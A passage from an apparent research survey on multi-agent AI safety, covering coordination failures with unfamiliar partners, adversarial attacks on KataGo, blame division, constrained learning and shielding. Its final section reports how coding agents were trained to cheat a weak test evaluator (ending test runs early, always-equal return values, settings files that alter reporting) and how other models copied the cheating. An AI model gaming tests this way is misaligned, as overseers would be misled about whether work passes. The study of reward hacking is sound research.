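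Suppose three training runs each produce a robot A and a robot B that have to pass each other in a corridor. In runs 1 and 3 the robots learn to keep left, and in run 2 they learn to keep right. The table shows how many rooms each pair cleans in a day.

| | B from run 1 | B from run 2 | B from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from run 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| A from run 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| A from run 3 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

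The diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, with an average $\bar D=20$. The other six cells average $\bar O=10$. The proportional loss is

$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}=\frac{20-10}{20}=50\%.$$

A designer who tested only the diagonal would see three perfect teams.

Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss in three small gridworld games where each agent sees only the area around it. In laser tag, an agent scores a point each time it hits the other twice. In another game, agents collect apples, and in the third, they walk to their destinations.

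| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The last two games show almost no loss, presumably because the agents hardly need to coordinate in them. Lanctot and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which each new policy trains against a mixture of earlier ones. This cut the loss in laser tag to 5.5% on the small map and 15.0% on the larger one, but it also reduced what the agents earned with their own training partners by about 7%.

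### Cooking with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the unfamiliar partner is a person. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it to earn 20 points as a team. Five kitchen layouts make coordination difficult in different ways, for example with narrow passages or a counter that separates the cooks.

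Some agents trained by self-play and others in a population of three. A third type trained with a model that imitated people and was based on about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen. The team used half of these recordings to build a second imitation model, the "proxy human", which it kept for testing.

Self-play agents did very well with each other and far worse with the proxy human. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored much higher with it. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In another kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until they gave in.

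The team then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the imitation model scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The advantage over self-play also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) when the analysis included 41 games that Carroll and colleagues had excluded, largely because the players were obstructing or watching the agent instead of cooking.

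Results obtained only with proxy humans deserve less weight. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by these proxy models with games played by people in three of the kitchens, and found that the models did not cover the full range of human behaviour.

### Other-Play and Hanabi

Using human data is one way to avoid private conventions. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that works without such data. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner at the first meeting, without time to learn.

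Their simplest example has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, since that earns the most with the training partner. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. If both choose the 0.9-point lever instead, they earn 0.9 every time.

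Self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest expected reward $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries, meaning ways to relabel states and actions that leave the game unchanged. During training, each agent therefore meets a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Shuffling the nine equal levers makes any agreement on one of them worthless, while the 0.9 lever always stays where it is.

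Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them in training. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another, a test known as cross-play.

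| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The card-prediction task trains agents to judge whether their own cards are playable. The loss with unfamiliar partners, calculated using Lanctot and colleagues' measure, falls from 89% in the first row of the table to 8% in the last, without lowering the score with the training partner. One self-play agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

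Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks, tied on two and lost on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Its much lower score with people shows that cross-play between seeds can overstate how well an agent will cooperate with outsiders. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses the same problem by examining how far coordination methods depend on implementation details.

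Other-Play also requires the designer to know the symmetries, and it doesn't remove every convention. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives shuffling the colours. Later methods don't require the designer to know the symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the agents discover useful symmetries themselves. Cui, Hu and colleagues avoid using symmetries in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training a series of policies, each of which responds to the one below it.

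### Melting Pot

Overcooked and Hanabi test agents that share a goal. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) extended such tests to competition and mixed motives. Researchers may train agents in Melting Pot's environments as much as they like, but the tests add other agents that they did not encounter in training. The first version had 21 environments and more than 80 tests.

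Tests differ in how much reward is available, so the team also trained an agent directly on each test to estimate what was achievable. The table shows three cases in which one agent joins seven or eight unfamiliar agents.

| Strangers | With training partners | With strangers | Agent trained on the test | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have settled on one of three equally good resources | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
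| Most play the safe option in a stag hunt | 41.6 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| All defend territory aggressively | 236.3 | 27.3 | 273.4 | 1.8 |

In the first case, the newcomer has learned a convention that doesn't match its partners'. The second agent had trained for the group's shared reward and learned to cooperate so reliably that it could not cope with partners that didn't cooperate. A version trained for its own reward scored lower with its training partners (29.5) but scored 26.4 in the same test. In the third case, the agents had learned to divide territory peacefully and could not defend it.

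Leibo and colleagues also filled every position with copies of a single agent. In a game about keeping chemical reactions going, one group averaged 237.9 points in training and 1.5 in this test. Each agent had learned one part of the job and relied on the others for the rest.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 environments and 250 tests. In one set of cooking tests, an agent that acted at random outscored every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of competent strangers while the trained agents interfered with them. The team also suggests recording the strangers' rewards, because a newcomer that scores well while those rewards fall is causing a side effect that its own score would not show.

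### Agents that adapt to strangers

Recent methods try to prepare an agent for many partners or let it identify its current partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes Fictitious Co-Play, in which an agent trains with self-play agents from different runs and stages of training. The paper's own method, GAMMA, learns a model that can generate new partners and can adjust that model with a small amount of human data.

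In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an Overcooked agent infers its partner's type of strategy during the game and adapts to it. In a study with 119 people, it scored significantly higher than GAMMA and than an agent trained against a fixed population. However, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes its agent as adapting to new partners with strategies similar to those it knows, so it could still fail with a partner whose strategy is very different.

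Communication helps only if the partner understands it. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined agents from separate training runs into teams of four. Teams without messages lost a little performance, and teams that had invented their own code lost clearly more. Teams using a code that the designers had tied to human language did not lose less than those with invented codes.

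Large language models have an advantage here because they already share a language. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) pairs agents that can talk freely but have no shared training or agreed protocol, to test whether a common language lets them work with unfamiliar partners. Natural language removes the need for a private code, but agents may still follow different conventions, as in the driving experiment with an emergency vehicle that Hammond and colleagues report. The agents could resolve such a difference by asking, if they notice it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) instead has an agent maintain a model of its partner and revise its plan accordingly.

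### Opponents that search for a weakness

The unfamiliar agents in these tests are merely different, but in *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents specifically to beat a given agent. Their targets were simulated wrestlers, penalty kickers and runners from the self-play experiments of Bansal and colleagues. They froze each target and trained an adversary against it, using less than 3% of the target's training steps.

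In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% by staying on the ground in a contorted position, which made the runner fall over or lose its way.

When the researchers then hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner saw, since it barely obstructed the runner physically. Hiding a normal blocker's position made the runner perform worse.

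Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in penalty kicks. Retraining the runner against the adversary protected it from that adversary, but Gleave and colleagues could then train a new one that beat the runner by physically getting in the way.

### Superhuman Go programs

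The simulated athletes were not especially skilled, and stronger agents might be safer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger.

Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game early, while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The team then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

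The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. But a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Other players used it against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one updated version, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same network using more search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

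| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences can't be ranked from these rows because the adversaries and amounts of search differ. The 81% figure came from a newly trained adversary that used less than 5% of the defended program's computation. More search helped but did not solve the problem, since searching 10 million positions can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

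All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. People find the variants about equally easy to answer, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the team suspects that the weakness comes from self-play rather than the type of network.

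### Why equilibrium play would be safe and self-play was not

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average score, the value $v$ of the game, whatever the opponent does. A policy's exploitability is how far the worst possible opponent can push it below that:

$$v-\min_{\pi_2}V^1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Exploitability is zero at an exact equilibrium. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the game is fair, $v$ is 0. KataGo's average score against an opponent that wins 97.3% of games is −0.946, so its exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

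Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, but they require each side to find a best response to the other, however unlikely the positions involved. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible states, and real self-play trains only on the tiny fraction reached in its own games. Suppose KataGo misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one self-play game in a million. Even if it loses every such game, its win rate hardly changes, so training gets little signal to correct the error. An opponent that can steer 97% of games into such positions wins almost every game.

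Ranking Go players by strength does not reveal KataGo's vulnerability, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. Freezing a policy after testing, which is common in safety-critical systems, helps attackers, who can then train against a policy that does not change.

### Different failures need different tests

The equilibrium guarantee does not extend to games with partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who have each learned a different equilibrium still get the value of the game when they meet. In the lever game, any lever is an equilibrium if both players choose it, but two players who have learned different levers earn nothing together. Each player's policy works well with its own partner, so the failure does not come from a lack of skill.

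Mistakes by the other player also have opposite effects in competitive and cooperative games. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent in a competitive game plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its opponent errs. In a cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets 1 when its partner makes the same kind of error.

Cross-play between separate training runs reveals clashing conventions, but it would probably have missed the ring attack, because several independently trained Go programs shared the weakness and none had learned to exploit it in the others. Training an adversary finds such weaknesses. In a cooperative task, however, a hostile partner can ruin the result by refusing to serve the soup, and that failure doesn't show whether the agent could work with a willing stranger. Gleave and colleagues limited their attacks to zero-sum games because even an optimal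 policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving.

More computation also helps with only one of the two problems. Deeper search made KataGo harder to beat, but an agent can't work out which of nine identical levers a stranger will pull, however much it searches. Agents with mixed motives can have both problems at once. The agents in Melting Pot that divided territory peacefully had a convention that worked among themselves, but it left them with no practice in defending against a neighbour that didn't follow it.

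## Simulated experiments: limiting joint side effects and dangerous exploration

A warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may leave room for people to pass, but several at once block it. Testing each robot alone would not reveal the problem. A designer can penalize the robots for the harm they do together, limit how much harm they may cause, or block dangerous combinations of actions before they happen. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in simulations where one developer controls every agent.

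### Dividing a joint penalty

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that cause little or no harm alone but cause harm together. Each robot's movements and task reward depend only on its own state and actions, but the penalty for side effects depends on all the robots, so no robot can work out alone how to reduce it.

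The RECON method starts with each robot computing the best policy for its own task. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for these policies. If the penalty is too high, a second program divides it among the robots, and each robot computes a new policy that reduces its own share. The task takes priority over the penalty throughout.

To divide the penalty $R_N(s)$ in a joint state $s$, RECON finds the lowest penalty that each robot could have brought about by changing only what it controls and what causes the harm. In the corridor, that means the shelf it carries, not its position. Robot $i$'s share $B_i$ is

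$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s),\qquad b_i(s)=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Big),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the alternatives open to robot $i$, $R_N^*$ is the highest possible penalty and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose robot A carries a large shelf and robot B a small one, for a joint penalty of 8. Two large shelves would bring the maximum of 12. Without A's shelf the penalty would be 2, and without B's it would be 6. Leaving out $\epsilon$,

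$$b_A=\tfrac12(12+8-2)=9,\qquad b_B=\tfrac12(12+8-6)=7,$$

so A pays $\tfrac{9}{16}\times 8=4.5$ and B pays 3.5. A could have removed three times as much of the penalty as B, yet its share is only slightly larger, because the formula adds $R_N^*$ to both scores.

This evening-out helps when two robots mop a floor that a single mopping would have warped. A comparison with inaction penalises neither robot, whereas RECON penalises each for half the damage. But RECON can also penalise a bystander. If the floor warps only when two robots mop it, and a third robot stays away, the third robot's score is half that of each of the others, so it is penalised for a fifth of the damage.

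Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three settings: underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, cooks handling food near rubbish bins, and the warehouse. They compared it with robots that ignored side effects, with an older way of dividing penalties called difference rewards, and with the considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues, adapted to robots that act at the same time. When half the robots updated their policies, penalties were lower with RECON than with any of these baselines in all three settings.

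Two small physical robots were also tested on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. They encountered side-effect states at a rate of 40.3% when they ignored side effects, 38.9% with difference rewards and 46.8% with the considerate reward. A version of RECON that also estimates penalties for situations outside the original policies reduced the rate to 10.3%. This version took longer to compute, needing 288 minutes for 100 simulated cooks, compared with 121 for the considerate reward.

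The monitor in these tests was given the penalty function, and the robots planned from models of their tasks instead of learning by trial and error, so the results don't show how RECON would perform alongside other learning agents. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) uses a learning method guided by models of human feedback, which outperformed methods without collaboration in two settings. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that the method's coordination step becomes intractable for large groups.

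A penalty can also discourage useful cooperation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about later errors seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours.

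### Why no division of blame is fully satisfactory

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, define blame for a group first and then use the Shapley value to divide it among the members. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, asked what a good division should look like. They start from the gap between the most a team could have earned and what it did earn. Four of the properties they consider are:

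- Efficiency: the agents' shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the gap receive equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent receives no blame if changing its policy would not have helped, either alone or together with changes by others.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame doesn't rise when it switches to a policy that earns the team as much or more, with the other agents' policies fixed.

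Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method of assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. A variant of the cabinet game shows the conflict. Two robots earn 6 in total if both go to the cabinet and 3 in total otherwise. Suppose A goes to the cabinet and B mops. The team earns 3 less than it could, and only B can close that gap, so invariance and efficiency require B to take all the blame. Now suppose A switches to mopping. The team still earns 3, so performance monotonicity requires A's blame to stay at zero. But the two robots are now in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency require each to take 1.5 of the blame.

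Existing methods give up different properties, as their results in this game show:

| Method | A at the cabinet, B mops | Both mop |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | A 0, B 3 | 1.5 each |
| Marginal contribution | A 0, B 3 | 0 each |
| Average participation | A 0, B 2 | 0.5 each |

The Shapley value gives up performance monotonicity. Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame for what it could have gained by changing its policy alone. When both robots mop, it assigns no blame, because the outcome improves only if both change. In other cases it assigns more blame than there is damage. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation as a compromise. It never assigns more blame than there is damage, but it usually leaves some of the damage unassigned.

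The choice matters if the blame becomes part of an agent's reward. In this game, the Shapley value gives A a useful reason to stay at the cabinet. But in a gridworld where one agent could override another's moves, the overriding agent received less Shapley blame when it acted on some false model of its partner than when it acted on a correct one. An agent trained to minimise that blame would have a reason to use the false model.

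Assigning blame also requires knowing the agents' policies. When Triantafyllou and colleagues estimated the policies from imperfect information, the straightforward calculation typically overestimated the agents' blame. A cautious version never overestimated it, but its estimates fell as the uncertainty grew. This uncertainty would persist for co-learners because their policies keep changing.

### Limits on cost instead of penalties

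A penalty lets an agent cause harm whenever the reward is high enough. A constrained Markov game instead keeps harm separate from reward and sets a limit on it. Each agent $i$ has a cost function $C^i$, for example one that charges 1 for each collision, and the joint policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$J_C^i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t C^i(s_t,a_t^i)\Big]\le c^i,$$

where $c^i$ is the limit. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces such models back to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000. The limit applies to an average. If an average of 0.1 collisions per day is acceptable, a policy that causes one collision every ten days satisfies the constraint, however bad that collision is.

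Agents can together break a shared limit even if each one checks its own update against it. Suppose two robots each enter a narrow corridor on 20% of their trips, independently, so both are there on 4% of trips, and the limit on such meetings is 10%. Robot A calculates that it can raise its own rate to 50%, since $0.5\times0.2=0.1$, and robot B reaches the same conclusion. After both updates, they meet on 25% of trips, because each calculation assumed the other robot would keep its old policy.

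Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, derived a bound on this effect. If the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, agent $i$'s cost satisfies

$$J_C^i(\bar\pi)\le J_C^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_h D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_C^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L^i$ is the estimated change in cost from agent $i$'s own update, assuming the other agents' policies stay fixed. $D$ measures how far each agent's policy has moved, and $A_C^i$ is how much an action adds to the agent's expected cost compared with its usual behaviour. The last term accounts for the error in $L^i$, which is small if every agent's policy moves only a little.

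Their algorithm, MACPO, uses the bound to update agents in sequence:

1. It estimates how each action affects reward and cost under the current joint policy.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent chooses the policy that most improves the team's reward, within its cost limit and a limit on how far its policy may move.
4. Each later agent takes the new policies of the agents before it into account when it estimates reward. It also sets aside part of its cost allowance to cover how far those agents have moved.
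5. After the last agent has updated, the algorithm collects new data and starts again.

In theory, the team's reward never falls and every joint policy during training respects the limits, but the steps must be very small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu^i$ is 39,600. If an agent is one unit below its cost limit, all the agents' policies together could then move by only about 0.000025.

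The practical version therefore relaxes the theory by measuring the average policy change over the states the agents visit, instead of the largest change in any state, and by using a linear approximation of cost. An update can then exceed the cost limit, in which case the agent takes a step that only reduces cost. Gu and colleagues also offer a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost and raises it while the agents are over the limit.

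The experiments tested both methods on simulated robots in which different agents control different parts of the same body and must keep it out of unsafe areas. Measured unsafe behavior fell to zero or nearly zero in every task, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. Safety reduced performance, since neither method earned more reward than the best unconstrained method on any task. The agents also started with unsafe policies and had to learn to meet the limits, so physical robots could cause damage early in training.

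### When the whole team shares one constraint

In the model of Gu and colleagues, each agent's cost depends on the state and its own action, so other agents affect that cost only through later states. This doesn't fit robots that move a shared load, where a collision counts against the whole team. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) tests such a case, in which three robots push a package around an obstacle to a goal. The baseline is MAPPO, an unconstrained method.

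| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided contact | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

To avoid the obstacle, one of the three robots may need to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. Penalizing all three equally for a collision discourages all of them, and they can end up in a deadlock.

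SafeDiSTL instead calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, by tracing the effect backwards through a simulator. If $z_i$ is the size of that effect for robot $i$, and the worst violation so far has just grown by $\Delta c$, the robot's cost among $N$ robots is

$$\tilde c_i=N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}.$$

If the three effects are 3, 1 and 1 and the increase is 10, the penalties are 18, 6 and 6, which average 10. The formula uses only the size of an effect, not its direction. A robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can therefore receive as large a penalty as one that pushes it closer, which Zheng and colleagues identify as something to improve.

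SafeDiSTL also lost less performance in a simulated traffic network, where agents control how many vehicles enter a central area. It completed 71.4% as many trips as the unconstrained method, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, at a similar level of overload. But the success rate in the package task fell to 3.5% with three obstacles. Even with one obstacle, the package touched it in 18% of test runs after training.

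Another method, *Co2PO* (2026), has agents post warnings on a shared board when they predict a hazard. Its final policies stayed within the safety limit in evaluation, but the agents exceeded it early in training, before they had learned to predict hazards.

### Blocking unsafe combinations

A shield is a program that checks actions before they take effect, so it can prevent violations from the first training step. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shielding from one agent to several. The designer writes a formal rule, such as "two robots never occupy the same cell", and supplies a rough model of how actions change the situation. A program then uses the rule and the model to compute the states from which the agents can always keep the rule.

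During learning, the shield checks every joint action. If the action would lead outside the safe states, the shield replaces it with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. Suppose robot A is in cell 3 of a corridor and robot B is in cell 4. If A chooses to stay and B chooses to move into A's cell, the shield makes B stay too and gives it a small penalty that B can learn from. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on what the robots have learned, so non-stationarity doesn't weaken it.

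ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tried raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield. This didn't reliably prevent collisions between agents that learned independently, and on two of the four maps those agents stopped trying to reach their targets. Agents trained with CQ-learning, a better algorithm that takes other agents into account where conflicts arise, still collided occasionally after 1,000 training episodes. The table gives the average results for CQ-learning with and without a shield.

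| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

No collisions occurred under either kind of shield. The central shield raised the reward on three maps, perhaps because blocking collisions made learning more stable. But the team could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents.

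Factored shields divide the map into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent can cross a border only when the shields on both sides allow it, which can delay the agent. In two navigation tasks with four agents, shielded agents never collided over 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the first task and 14,419 times in the second. The unshielded agents earned more reward in the second task.

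### Shields without a central controller

A central shield has to see every agent's choice before any of them acts. If each agent has only its own shield, that shield must account for anything the others might do. Suppose two robots with large shelves can each enter a corridor or wait, and the only unsafe combination is for both to enter. Entering is safe for either robot only if the other waits, so separate shields that allow only unconditionally safe actions make both robots wait forever.

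Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with contracts, which are sets of promises about what the agents will do. If B's shield always makes B wait, A's shield can let A enter. Before training, a program checks that the promises in each contract are enough to keep the common safety rule and that the agents' shields can enforce them. During training, another program tries different contracts that passed this check and favours those that bring the team more reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the safety guarantee holds throughout each episode.

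In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. The conservative shield used for comparison keeps the runner away from the doors because a holder might leave. A contract that requires the holders to stay lets the runner through. In three of the six test environments, including this one, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule.

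*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) had already let separate shields rely on guarantees from other agents. According to Adalat and colleagues, that method requires a fixed order in which each agent relies only on those before it, while their contracts allow agents to rely on each other. Their search still requires a lot of computation. In the largest environments, it covered up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified at most 390.

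### Knowledge and control that these methods require

MACPO needs no model of the environment, but it does need a cost signal that indicates when the agents have caused harm. Because it learns from violations, some must occur before it can learn to avoid them. A shield needs a model that covers every relevant danger, and its guarantee fails if the model is wrong. For example, a shield built for robots that stop immediately would not prevent a collision on a wet floor where they slide.

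MACPO and shielding also need control over the whole group, because MACPO coordinates all the agents' updates during training and a shield must be able to override any agent. Two robots leased from different suppliers would meet neither condition unless the suppliers agreed on a common system. Contracts remove the need for a central controller while the robots work, but A's safety still depends on B having a shield that enforces B's promise.

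Limited access to information is a further obstacle. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) criticises existing decentralised algorithms for assuming that every agent can observe the global state, which a robot that sees only its own corridor cannot do.

The designer must also know in advance which harm to measure or forbid. Researchers proposed general impact penalties for single agents because listing every harm is difficult, and with several agents the list must also cover harmful combinations of actions. A shield that prevents collisions, for example, would still let several robots fill a corridor with shelves, because they can block it without touching each other.

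## Language-model experiments: reward hacking that spreads between agents

Developers often split a programming job among several language-model agents. One agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it, and each works from what the others have written. If one agent learned in training to cheat its tests, the others can see how it cheats. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the others then start cheating too.

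### How the source agents learned to cheat

The tasks were hard programming-contest problems, 1,461 for training and 163 for testing. An agent submits a program, possibly with extra files, and an automatic evaluator runs it on up to ten test cases. The evaluator is weak because it also loads the submitted files, which can interfere with the testing. Hu and colleagues looked for three known ways to bypass it. A submission can stop the test run before it records a failure, return a value that counts as equal to any answer, or add a settings file that changes how the results are reported.

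A second, strict evaluator runs the program separately and compares its output with the right answer as text, which blocks all three bypasses. The team counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained a bypass, passed the weak evaluator and failed the strict one. It required all three because the bypass code may never run, or the program may be correct anyway. The team inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label. The test misses other kinds of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program, which some of the trained models also did.

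To create cheating agents, the team started with four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the bypasses and described them as misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, they gave each model 500 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the weak evaluator. All four models learned to cheat, although their instructions in this last stage didn't mention cheating. Two of them almost never mentioned it in their written reasoning. In separate runs, the instructions described the bypasses and prohibited them, which delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

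Two of the trained models then served as sources. The one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B cheated mainly by using the settings file, and the one based on Gemma-3-12B mainly by stopping the tests early. Versions that had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, spread almost no cheating, causing a rate of at most 2.1% in any target.

### Spread through code, shared memory and plans

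The main experiment had fourteen target models, none of which the team had trained to cheat. Before writing its own program, each target read three, five or ten passing submissions that a source had written for other tasks. The prompt described them as solutions from the team's library that had passed the automatic tests.

The team also tried two other channels. In the shared-memory channel, the source and target solved the same tasks over 12 rounds, and the target could look up earlier submissions and their test results. In the plan channel, the source described an approach in words and the target wrote the code. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks for seven of the targets. The plan column covers a single attempt per task.

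| Target | Ten examples, settings-file source | Ten examples, early-stop source | Shared memory, settings-file source | Plan, settings-file source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 10.2 |
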